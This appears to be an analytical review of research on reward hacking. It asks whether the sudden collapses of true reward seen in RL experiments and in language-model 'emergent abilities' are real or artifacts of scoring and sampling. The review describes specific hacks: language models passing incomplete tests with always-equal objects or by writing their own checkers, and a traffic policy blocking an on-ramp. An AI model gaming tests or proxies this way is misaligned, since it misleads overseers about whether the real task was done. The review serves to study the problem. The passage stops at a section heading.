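# Whether sharp transitions in reward hacking are real or measurement artifacts

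## What is disputed and what "sudden" can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Designers rarely have a scoring rule that captures exactly what they want, so they use one that is easy to compute, and the system sometimes finds ways to raise the score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. In several experiments, the outcome the designers wanted improved for a while and then collapsed, apparently all at once, as training went on or as the system grew more capable. It is an open question how much of that abruptness comes from the system and how much from the way researchers scored and sampled it.

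### A cleaning robot

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but training gives a point only for the attic. The owner's total is the true reward, the outcome the designers want, measured separately from the training signal. The training score is the proxy reward, the measurable signal that stands in for the true reward during training. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 and 1, so training favors the worse result.

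Rewarding the robot for both the attic and the bedroom would remove the problem if the robot could only pick a set of rooms, because no set would then score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's reward. This no longer holds if the robot can choose among sets at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that some change in these probabilities will then raise one reward and lower the other, unless the two rewards rank every such mixture of sets identically or one of them is constant. Almost any proxy can therefore go wrong in principle, so it matters how it goes wrong.

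The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. One day of cleaning is a rollout, a single sampled attempt at the task. If the program rewards the robot for every room whose dust sensor reads zero, a robot that throws a cloth over the sensor has found an exploit, a specific behavior that earns proxy reward without doing the task. If it does this on 3 days out of 100, its hacking rate is 3%. The engineers periodically save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. They may also train the robot several times with identical settings but a different seed, the random starting point of a run. One robot may discover the cloth trick in the second week and another in the fifth.

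### The typical plot

Skalse and colleagues draw the standard picture of reward hacking. The true reward and the proxy reward rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded language models for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and used a held-out complete set to measure the true reward. The share of incomplete tests passed rose to 0.86, while the share of complete tests passed peaked at 0.49 near training step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hacking rate did not settle above a quarter until about step 164. Between those steps, the models wrote more and more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. The estimated time of the collapse therefore differs by about sixty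 steps depending on whether it is read from the true reward or the hacking rate.

The shape alone is no sign of abruptness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answer a human would prefer. They let one large reward model play the part of the human judges and used smaller ones as proxies. In the simplest version of their experiment a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the best. The true reward then follows

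R(d) = d(α − βd),

where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value by d = α/β. Nothing about it is sudden. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at up to n = 60,000, a genuine advance prediction.

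### Four claims inside one word

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the term "phase transition" for a capability threshold at which a system's behavior changes in kind and its true reward falls sharply. They add that such events come with little prior warning. That packs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The curve is discontinuous. The true reward has one value just before some point and a clearly different value just after it, however closely the experimenter spaces the measurements.
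2. The curve is continuous but steep.
3. The earlier points did not predict the fall.
4. The policy now does a different kind of thing, as opposed to more of the same. This is a switch.

Discontinuity is the hardest form of suddenness to establish, because curves are measured only at separate points, and a large change between neighboring points fits a jump and a steep slope equally well. There is also reason to doubt that true jumps occur within a single training run. A policy's expected reward is a sum over situations and actions, with each reward weighted by how often the policy encounters it, so an update that changes those frequencies slightly also changes the sum slightly. This does not limit how steep the change can be, though, and a drop that takes ten steps is effectively a jump to an engineer who saves a checkpoint every hundred steps.

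A rise in reward hacking can be steep without being surprising. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, one of which let a model write the function that tested its own answer. Some policies that hardly hacked at the start rapidly increased their use of this exploit once training began. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, and they tried to forecast that step before training. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and anything else. It repeatedly draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities and updates the probabilities based on what it drew.

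They fitted the rule for the shifts to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then applied it to eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model not used in the fitting. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3%, and the forecast ranking of the set-ups by onset correlated with the real ranking at 0.85. Forecasting five further runs from five real runs of the target set-up was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which suggests that onset varies a lot from seed to seed.

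Deng and colleagues' forecasts relied on earlier runs on the same problems with the same loophole, and on a detector that already recognized the hack. The starting hacking rate alone was not enough, since some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset. Whether a transition is unpredictable therefore depends on who is predicting it and from what data. Here the fall was predictable from other runs, which is a weaker result than predicting it from the early part of the same run's curve.

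A model can also switch from one behavior to another without a discontinuity in its hacking rate, as in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues. When asked to sort a list, the model sorted it at step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that makes every equality check come out true, which passes the proxy tests without sorting anything. There is no intermediate form between these two answers, but the hacking rate still passed through intermediate values. It was about 0.25 near step 164 and about 0.40 near step 180, and it plateaued near 0.65. This is possible because the policy produces a mixture of both kinds of rollout, and their proportions can change gradually.

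Averaging several runs can smooth out jumps that happened at different steps in each run. But averaging is unlikely to fully explain the 0.40 rate, which describes a checkpoint that Beigi and colleagues copied and continued training. A 40% rate might also mean either that the model hacked every problem 40% of the time or that it always hacked 40% of the problems. In the second case, the model's behavior on each problem could still have changed abruptly.

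### Three explanations of a sharp fall

Pan and colleagues hold that some of the falls are real switches. In their experiments, larger policies changed strategies and the true reward dropped at the same point. In the robot example, the robot cleans while it is too clumsy to handle a cloth. Once it can cover the sensor reliably, covering it earns more reward than cleaning, so it stops cleaning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which hacking recedes during training while the models solve problems honestly, then returns. The experimenters capped the number of correct rollouts that could count toward each update at values from 50 down to 10. With tighter caps, the honest phase was shorter and hacking returned sooner. This is decent evidence that the reward for honest work relative to hacking drives the change, but it doesn't show how abrupt the change is.

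On the opposing view, the sharpness is an artifact of scoring or sampling, not a property of the policy. This argument developed in the debate over emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, distinguish the sharpness of these jumps from their unpredictability and trace both to three sources: a score that distorts smooth progress, too little test data to detect small values, and too few large models in the comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes the scoring problem. Let Z be a hidden score that changes smoothly as a model grows, and let τ be a cutoff. A benchmark that records only successes and failures measures the probability that Z exceeds τ, which can rise sharply even when Z rises slowly.

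Suppose the robot skips one more corner of the house each week, so dust builds up steadily, and the owner marks the house "clean" or "dirty" by a fixed limit on dust. The owner will mark it "clean" for months and then "dirty" every week after that. A plot of the marks will have a sudden drop even though the robot's behavior changed gradually.

This argument applies to reward hacking only by analogy, since Schaeffer and colleagues tested abilities, not exploits. It also does not explain all the results on abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced a pass-or-fail score with a continuous error measure and found that the results still fell into two separate clusters.

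A third possibility is that the behavior really does change quickly, but by growing continuously from a small beginning. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company's account of its own experiments on a one-billion-parameter language model, gives a small-scale example. The researchers secretly rewarded the model for using an arbitrary word, such as "silver", in short texts on unrelated subjects. The share of texts containing the word stayed near zero, then rose to about half in roughly 20 training steps.

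In a related test on stories about a forest, the number of steps before a word appeared in half the stories depended on how common it was beforehand. A word present in 7.81% of the original stories needed 11 steps, and one present in 0.47% needed 44. A word that started at 0.16% had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. A text either contains the word or it does not, so the rise cannot be an artifact of applying a cutoff to a hidden score. But a plot with a point every 50 steps would show a jump. The model is tiny and the exploit is a toy, so the exact numbers probably don't apply far beyond this test.

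### What the horizontal axis measures

Whether a transition looks sudden also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Pan and colleagues use optimization power, meaning the range of policies a system can effectively search, which they vary through model size, number of training steps, the precision of the system's actions, and the quality of its observations. Gao and colleagues use distance from the starting policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against automatic checkers, plots correctness against the checker's reward.

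That last choice brings out something a time axis hides. Let *p* be the share of answers the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of the total. Differentiating, correctness falls exactly when

p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′,

with primes for rates of change: the drift toward hacks among accepted answers has to outweigh the gain from wider acceptance. If the checker accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are hacks, 48% of all answers are correct. Let acceptance rise to 65% and the hacked share to 30%, and correctness slips to 45.5% while the reward still improves. How steep this looks against training steps depends partly on how fast the reward happens to be rising. Plotted against the reward itself, the same decline may be gentle.

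Evidence about one axis may not apply to another. Gao and colleagues found that the fall in true reward changed smoothly and substantially with the size of the reward model. It hardly changed when they increased the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. They tried only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that a smooth trend along one axis doesn't guarantee one along every other. A model-size curve also differs from a training curve in that its neighboring points are separate networks, each trained from its own random start, rather than the same network a few updates apart. The gap between them therefore mixes the effect of size with random variation between seeds.

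### What hangs on the answer

Whether a sharp transition is real affects whether anyone can extrapolate a trend and get a warning before the true reward drops. If the sharp drop is an artifact, a finer score would have shown the decline early, and ordinary trend-fitting works. If the exploit grows continuously from a rare beginning, there is a warning, but it may be faint and brief, and finding it takes many rollouts. A real switch is worse, because the true reward can look healthy right up to the change. Pan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that extrapolation alone cannot keep such systems safe. Gao and colleagues, whose own curves are smooth, allow that "phase changes" could break their trends.

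Even then, something other than the reward curves might give a warning. Beigi and colleagues questioned their models about a fixed set of hacked programs and scored how well the answers identified the gap between the proxy and the true tests. That score crossed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of rollouts, those with high scores had a hacking rate of 37% only 20 steps later.

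## The 2022 experiments that reported phase transitions

The claim that reward hacking can set in as a phase transition comes mainly from one set of experiments. Pan and colleagues designed nine training tasks with flawed proxy rewards, trained neural networks of many sizes on each, and compared the proxy reward with the true reward at each size. In five of the nine tasks, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop looked sudden, and Pan and colleagues reported it as a phase transition.

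### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

The tasks run in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. One road layout has an on-ramp where cars merge onto a highway, and the other has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The policy sets the acceleration of each of its cars based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

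In the COVID simulator, the policy acts as a government that can raise, lower or keep its social distancing level, which has five stages. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulator, the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes, using the last four hours of readings and doses. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the policy flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

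Pan and colleagues sort the flawed rewards into three types. A misweighted proxy has the right goals in the wrong proportions, such as a traffic reward that puts too little weight on hard acceleration and therefore on carbon emissions. An ontological error replaces one quantity with another that seems to capture the same idea, such as using average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

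They trained each policy on the proxy reward alone and then scored it on the true reward. To vary capability, they changed the width and depth of the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates expected reward. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the networks, ranged over two to four orders of magnitude depending on the simulator. They kept the original code's training settings where it had them, except for the network size and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network.

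"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" marks each phase transition on its plots with a dashed red line at the model size where the proxy reward rose rapidly and the true reward dropped rapidly. It gives no numerical rule for what counts as rapid.

### The highway merge

Their main example is the on-ramp. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter, but the proxy uses the average speed of all the cars. With small policies, the controlled car merges, and the highway traffic slows slightly to let it in. Larger policies stop the car on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the highway traffic doesn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

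Suppose there are N cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all N + 1 cars travel at speed v. If it stops, the highway cars travel a little faster, at v + Δ, and the stopped car contributes zero. The average speed is then N(v + Δ)/(N + 1), which is higher than v exactly when

NΔ > v.

If merging slows every car from 30 to 28 meters per second, stopping instead of merging raises the average speed once there are more than 14 cars on the highway. With 20 cars, the increase is only about 2%, but the added commute time keeps growing for as long as the simulation runs.

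This explains why the exploit exists, but not why only the larger networks use it. Network size does not appear in the inequality, and even a very small network could probably represent a rule as simple as braking on the ramp. Size more likely affects whether training finds the rule. If so, the size at which policies start blocking the ramp could also depend on the learning rate and the seed, and a single run at each size can't separate these effects.

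The on-ramp task is also an extreme case, because it was the only one of the four cases in Pan and colleagues' main analysis where proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. They calculated the correlation over 30 rollouts for each of two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward. In most of the tasks the correlation was positive, and hacking happened anyway.

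Whether average speed, the proxy, correlates positively with the true reward depends on how the controlled cars drive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator and found that when these cars drove like humans, higher average speed went with shorter commutes, and so with a higher true reward. This correlation broke down when they trained a policy on the proxy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so average speed looks like a good measure of traffic flow until a policy does this.

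### The COVID, glucose and Riverraid tasks

In the COVID task, the proxy combines the number of infections with the severity of social distancing, and the true reward also counts the political cost of restrictions. The larger policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It therefore did well on health and the economy, but it acted before the public could see much reason for restrictions, which Pan and colleagues treat as politically costly.

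The paper counts the epidemic result as a phase transition, but it is a less convincing switch than the on-ramp result. Both policies tighten restrictions as the epidemic develops, and they differ mainly in when. A policy could tighten one, two or ten days earlier, so many intermediate behaviors are possible. If the true reward fell sharply between two neighboring network sizes, either the timing jumped or the political cost is very sensitive to small changes in timing. Comparing one small and one large policy doesn't show which.

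In the glucose task, the true reward fell gradually. The proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward is based on the expected cost of treatment to a patient who can't easily pay. Larger policies reduced the risk more but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency-room visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger policies spent more on extra insulin than they saved on visits. One would expect a gradual decline here, since a policy can always give slightly more insulin.

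One of the five cases of misalignment, the glucose simulator, is debatable as an example of reward hacking because it depends on which reward the experimenters call the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health risk the true reward. By that standard, the larger networks in the 2022 experiments were better.

In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the policy for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for getting further, so both rewards went up. Pan and colleagues report that some policies instead found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which earns the proxy reward for survival. They do not report that this began at a particular network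 size.

### Other ways to make a policy more capable

Larger networks don't always produce better policies, so Pan and colleagues also tried three other measures of capability, each on a single task.

They varied the length of training in Riverraid, where the true reward was for surviving and moving smoothly and the proxy penalized jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but further training lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulator, where the proxy again used speed in place of commute time, they varied how precisely the policy could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a smaller ε means finer control. At a fixed network size, finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulator, they gave the policy better information about the epidemic by testing more of the population.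 The proxy reward again barely changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

All three checks support the claim that more capable policies can earn less true reward. They provide much less evidence that the drop is sudden, since Pan and colleagues describe none of them as a phase transition. The reported transitions all occur as network size increases, where the effect of size is mixed with differences between seeds.

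The control and testing results also differ from the description of a phase transition, in which the proxy reward rises rapidly as the true reward falls. Here the true reward fell while the proxy reward barely rose. So policies with nearly equal proxy rewards can have quite different true rewards, and which one a training run produces may be partly a matter of chance. The on-ramp arithmetic above, where blocking gains only about 2%, is consistent with this.

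### How far the results support a sudden change

The objection to pass-or-fail scoring doesn't apply directly to these experiments, because commute time, infections and treatment costs are continuous and the true reward averages them. If a car waits a little longer on the ramp, the true reward falls a little.

A continuous reward can still fall steeply when the policy changes only slightly, because a rollout contains many decisions. The glucose policy makes 288 a day. If its chance of giving a dangerous dose at each decision rises from 0.1% to 1%, its chance of giving at least one in a day rises from about 25% to about 94%. The patient would be in real danger more often, even though the change in the policy was small and continuous. Laidlaw and colleagues give a related example, in which two glucose policies choose similar doses in any given situation but produce very different glucose levels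 over time.

The bigger problem is the small number of measurements. Pan and colleagues collected policies from the traffic and COVID simulators into the Polynomaly benchmark, which has 10 to 23 labeled policies per task. If ten networks were evenly spaced on a log scale over two orders of magnitude, each would have about 1.7 times as many parameters as the one before, or about 2.8 times over four orders of magnitude. Any change between two neighboring sizes looks like a jump. The plots may contain somewhat more points than the benchmark, because the benchmark leaves some policies out.

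Each policy's true reward is an average over 5 rollouts in the traffic task and 32 in the COVID task. Five is very few for a task in which one blocked ramp can dominate the average. More seriously, Pan and colleagues do not report training several seeds at each size, and they describe no error bars on the size curves. A drop between two sizes could therefore be partly due to luck in training. They also plotted the proxy and true rewards on separate vertical scales, so how steep each curve looks depends on the scale they chose for it.

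One author also labeled each policy "acceptable", "problematic" or "ambiguous" by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. That is reasonable for testing detectors, but it removes the middle of the range and makes the gap between good and bad policies look wider. The ambiguous labels suggest that some policies had intermediate true rewards, which fits a steep slope better than a clean jump.

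The benchmark asks whether a detector can spot a problematic policy without access to the true reward. The detector gets a trusted policy, usually a small or medium-sized one, and measures how far the unknown policy's action probabilities are from the trusted one's. One of the distances Pan and colleagues used is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

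where P and Q are the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They computed it repeatedly during each rollout and took either the average or the range. No single detector was best on every task.

These detectors identify policies that have already gone wrong, so they don't contradict the claim that phase transitions come with little warning. Plotting the distance against network size could help test that claim by showing whether behavior was already drifting at sizes where the true reward still looked good. But the distance might miss some hacks, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies with similar action probabilities can have very different outcomes.

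### Later experiments in the same simulators

No one appears to have published a repeat of the size curves with more closely spaced network sizes or several seeds per size. Other researchers have reused the simulators, mostly to test remedies for reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the traffic simulator, and the controlled cars block the ramp there too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) covers traffic, COVID and glucose but keeps the network size fixed in each, so it adds no data to the size curves.

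The most informative results come from Laidlaw and colleagues, who also used fixed sizes but trained five seeds for every setting. They started the traffic policy from an imitation of human driving and trained it on average speed. The median true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 to −57.38, with a standard deviation of 3.53 across seeds, so blocking the ramp was not a fluke of one run. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93. However, they tuned the training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur, so the result provides little evidence of how often it would occur otherwise.

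They then added a penalty for reaching situations that the imitation policy rarely reaches. One version of the penalty also took account of the action in each situation. They varied the penalty's strength in small steps, so the sweep is finer than the 2022 size curves, though along a different axis. The table below shows the median true reward and the standard deviation across the five seeds, in thousands, for the sweep whose values match their traffic results.

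| Penalty strength | Situations and actions | Situations only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | −58.21 ± 5.52 | −61.85 ± 2.22 |
| 0.00001 | −54.35 ± 2.81 | −59.82 ± 2.85 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 ± 30.28 | −56.53 ± 10.66 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 ± 0.06 | −42.24 ± 22.01 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 ± 0.29 | −2.18 ± 0.42 |

With the penalty on situations and actions, almost all of the change in true reward happens within a factor of four in penalty strength. At 0.00002 the median policy does well, but the standard deviation is very large, at 30.28. The standard deviation would be similar, about 30.5, if two of the five seeds had blocked the ramp and earned about −57 while the other three had merged and earned about −1.3. Laidlaw and colleagues do not list the individual seeds, so this split is an inference, but it suggests that chance decides which kind of policy training produces at this setting. An experimenter with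 one seed per setting would have seen a sharp jump just below or just above 0.00002.

The results are less clear-cut when the penalty is on situations alone. At 0.00004 the median true reward is −42.24, and with five seeds the median is the score of an actual run. At least one policy therefore scored far worse than merging but well above the worst level. Such in-between results are evidence against the idea that this simulator allows only two outcomes. They don't show what the car was doing, since a policy that blocks the ramp in most rollouts could have the same average as one that delays merging in all of them.

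Both sweeps support a real and steep change in the policies' behavior, but they don't show at what network size it occurs. Weakening the penalty lets training move the policy further from human driving, which resembles a gain in capability, but a larger network may allow this in a different way.

### Size in language models

More recent results also cast doubt on whether larger networks generally do worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training language models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grading the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models provided an independent score, the nearest available stand-in for the true reward. All three sizes reached similar rewards from the training grader, but the larger models scored higher with the panel.

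Three sizes are too few to rule out a threshold at some other size. The comparison with the 2022 experiments is also loose, because a larger pretrained language model starts reinforcement learning with more knowledge and skill, whereas a larger traffic network only starts with more random parameters. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "bigger policies hack more" as a general law.

Hacking has also proved more predictable in at least one language-model setting than the 2022 experiments implied. Deng and colleagues tested their simulator of hacking by changing the model size, number of rollouts, learning rate or order of the problems, one at a time. It tracked how each change moved the onset of hacking. They recommend it for comparing the risk of different training set-ups and do not claim that it reproduces every detail of training. The simulator also relies on earlier runs, which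 the designers of a new traffic system wouldn't have.

### What a rerun would take

*Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025) makes public the four simulators and their misspecified rewards. These are enough to train new policies at sizes between the largest one that merges and the smallest one that blocks the ramp, with several seeds at each size, and to record how long each car waits as well as the average reward.

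Testing whether the threshold varies between seeds seems to need only modest compute. The traffic networks that Laidlaw and colleagues used have roughly 800,000 parameters, and each run took 250 rounds of training on 40,000 simulated steps, or 10 million steps in total. Training ten network sizes with five seeds each would take 500 million steps. If the policies from every seed began to block the ramp at about the same network size, the threshold would be a property of the task and the training method. If they started blocking at different sizes, as they seem to have done at one penalty strength, the chance of blocking rises with size, and the size at which the 2022 drop appeared was partly luck. Anyone with the saved networks could run the original policies for more rollouts with even less compute, but this would only reduce the noise in the existing points.

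## The dispute over emergent abilities in language models

In 2022, the same year Pan and colleagues reported phase transitions in reward hacking, Wei, Tay and colleagues made a similar claim about the skills of language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They adapted their general notion of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, one of Pan's co-authors, and also spoke of phase transitions. In their typical plot, the score stays near random guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it.

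One example is arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple sums such as three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted such abilities, and warned that new risks might also emerge with scale.

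Wei and colleagues also noted that scoring long answers by exact match can make steady gains look sudden. They thought this was at best part of the explanation for emergent abilities, while Schaeffer and colleagues argued that it was the main explanation.

### How a smooth probability becomes a sharp score

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If the benchmark accepts only exact matches, the model's expected score is

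p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers work out as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to its exact-match score, while the smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 56. The expected number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in p.

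To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss of a model with N parameters is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α) and the exact-match score is

exp(−L(N/c)^α).

When plotted against the logarithm of N, this score stays near zero for a long stretch and then rises, although the loss does not change abruptly.

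The formula also limits how sharp the rise can be. With b = −α, a model with N parameters gets all L tokens right as often as a model L^(1/b) times smaller gets a single token right. A longer answer therefore shifts the rise toward larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis of model size. Going from 10% to 90% accuracy requires a model about 22^(1/b) times larger, which is 22 times if b is 1 and roughly 480 times if b is 0.5.

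A published curve that climbs faster than this must have an additional cause. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and the loss on a particular task might fall faster than the loss on general text. The comparison might also include too few large models to show most of the climb, which is another of their explanations for sharp curves.

The assumption that errors are independent also matters, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false. If a model either knows how to carry a digit or doesn't, its errors will tend to occur in the same answers, so more answers will be entirely right than p^L predicts. If the ten tokens are always all right or all wrong, the exact-match score equals p, so the scoring does not make the transition any sharper.

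Multiple-choice answers are usually very short, so the p^L argument doesn't help there, but a cutoff in the grading has a similar effect. The standard grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, moving the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1.

### Rescored sums, a survey of benchmarks and invented jumps

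Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on four GPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement looked smooth. Because the outputs hadn't changed, the difference could come only from the scoring.

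They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. The score fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts, so the errors were probably close enough to independent for the formula to work, at least in arithmetic.

But four models are too few to establish that the change is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and an abrupt change between those two sizes would leave the same four points. The test is good evidence that exact match exaggerates the change, but weaker evidence that the underlying change is gradual.

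Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They measured sharpness by dividing the total change in a score across model sizes by the typical change between neighboring sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics.

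The rescoring that followed is more convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had shown a jump in the multiple-choice grade, and replaced the grade with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared under this metric, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some sharp curves might be due to chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. It puts the number at about a million, but its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for a few curves to look sharp by chance.

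Finally, they produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders of different sizes to compress images and then rebuild them. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped at a particular size. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group was right. These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but they can't show how many of the published jumps arose that way.

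The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' announcement. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper more cautiously claims that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artifacts, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have any.

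It also concedes that the best metric depends on what people care about. If someone needs all ten digits of a number to be correct, an answer with one wrong digit may be worthless, and a jump in exact match is then a real jump in usefulness. The smoother score would have made that jump easier to predict but no less important.

### What the smoother scores measure

Rescoring is informative only if the new score tracks the ability in question. Wei and colleagues had already compared loss with accuracy on six BIG-Bench tasks in 2022, and found that loss improved even at model sizes where accuracy was near chance. This supports the argument that a pass-or-fail score hides progress.

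But they also looked separately at the correct and incorrect options on the three multiple-choice tasks, and found that the loss fell for both because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for correct and incorrect options separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially. So some of the early improvement in loss came from the models becoming less overconfident, and is weak evidence that they were getting closer to the correct answers.

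The Brier score has the same weakness. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter always scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model's score is twice as good, even though neither model has any information about the answer. This effect could account for some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores.

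Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used that baseline of 0.75 in their reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, even when their sizes differed.

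On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems, and a Chinese translation of those problems.

To check whether scoring explained the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but to no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by spreading its probability evenly across the options. On this evidence, the models had learned nothing useful for these exams until their loss fell to about 2.2.

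However, Du and colleagues describe the scores as climbing gradually after that point. Their formula sets performance to zero above the threshold and lets it follow a steadily rising curve below it, so the scores can start to rise without a jump. Extrapolating from the early checkpoints would still fail, because flat scores give no hint of when the rise will begin. The result is therefore good evidence that some abilities are hard to predict from their past scores, but little evidence that they appear all at once.

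The check also covers only two of the four datasets, both multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues note that the figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

### What a single run per size leaves out

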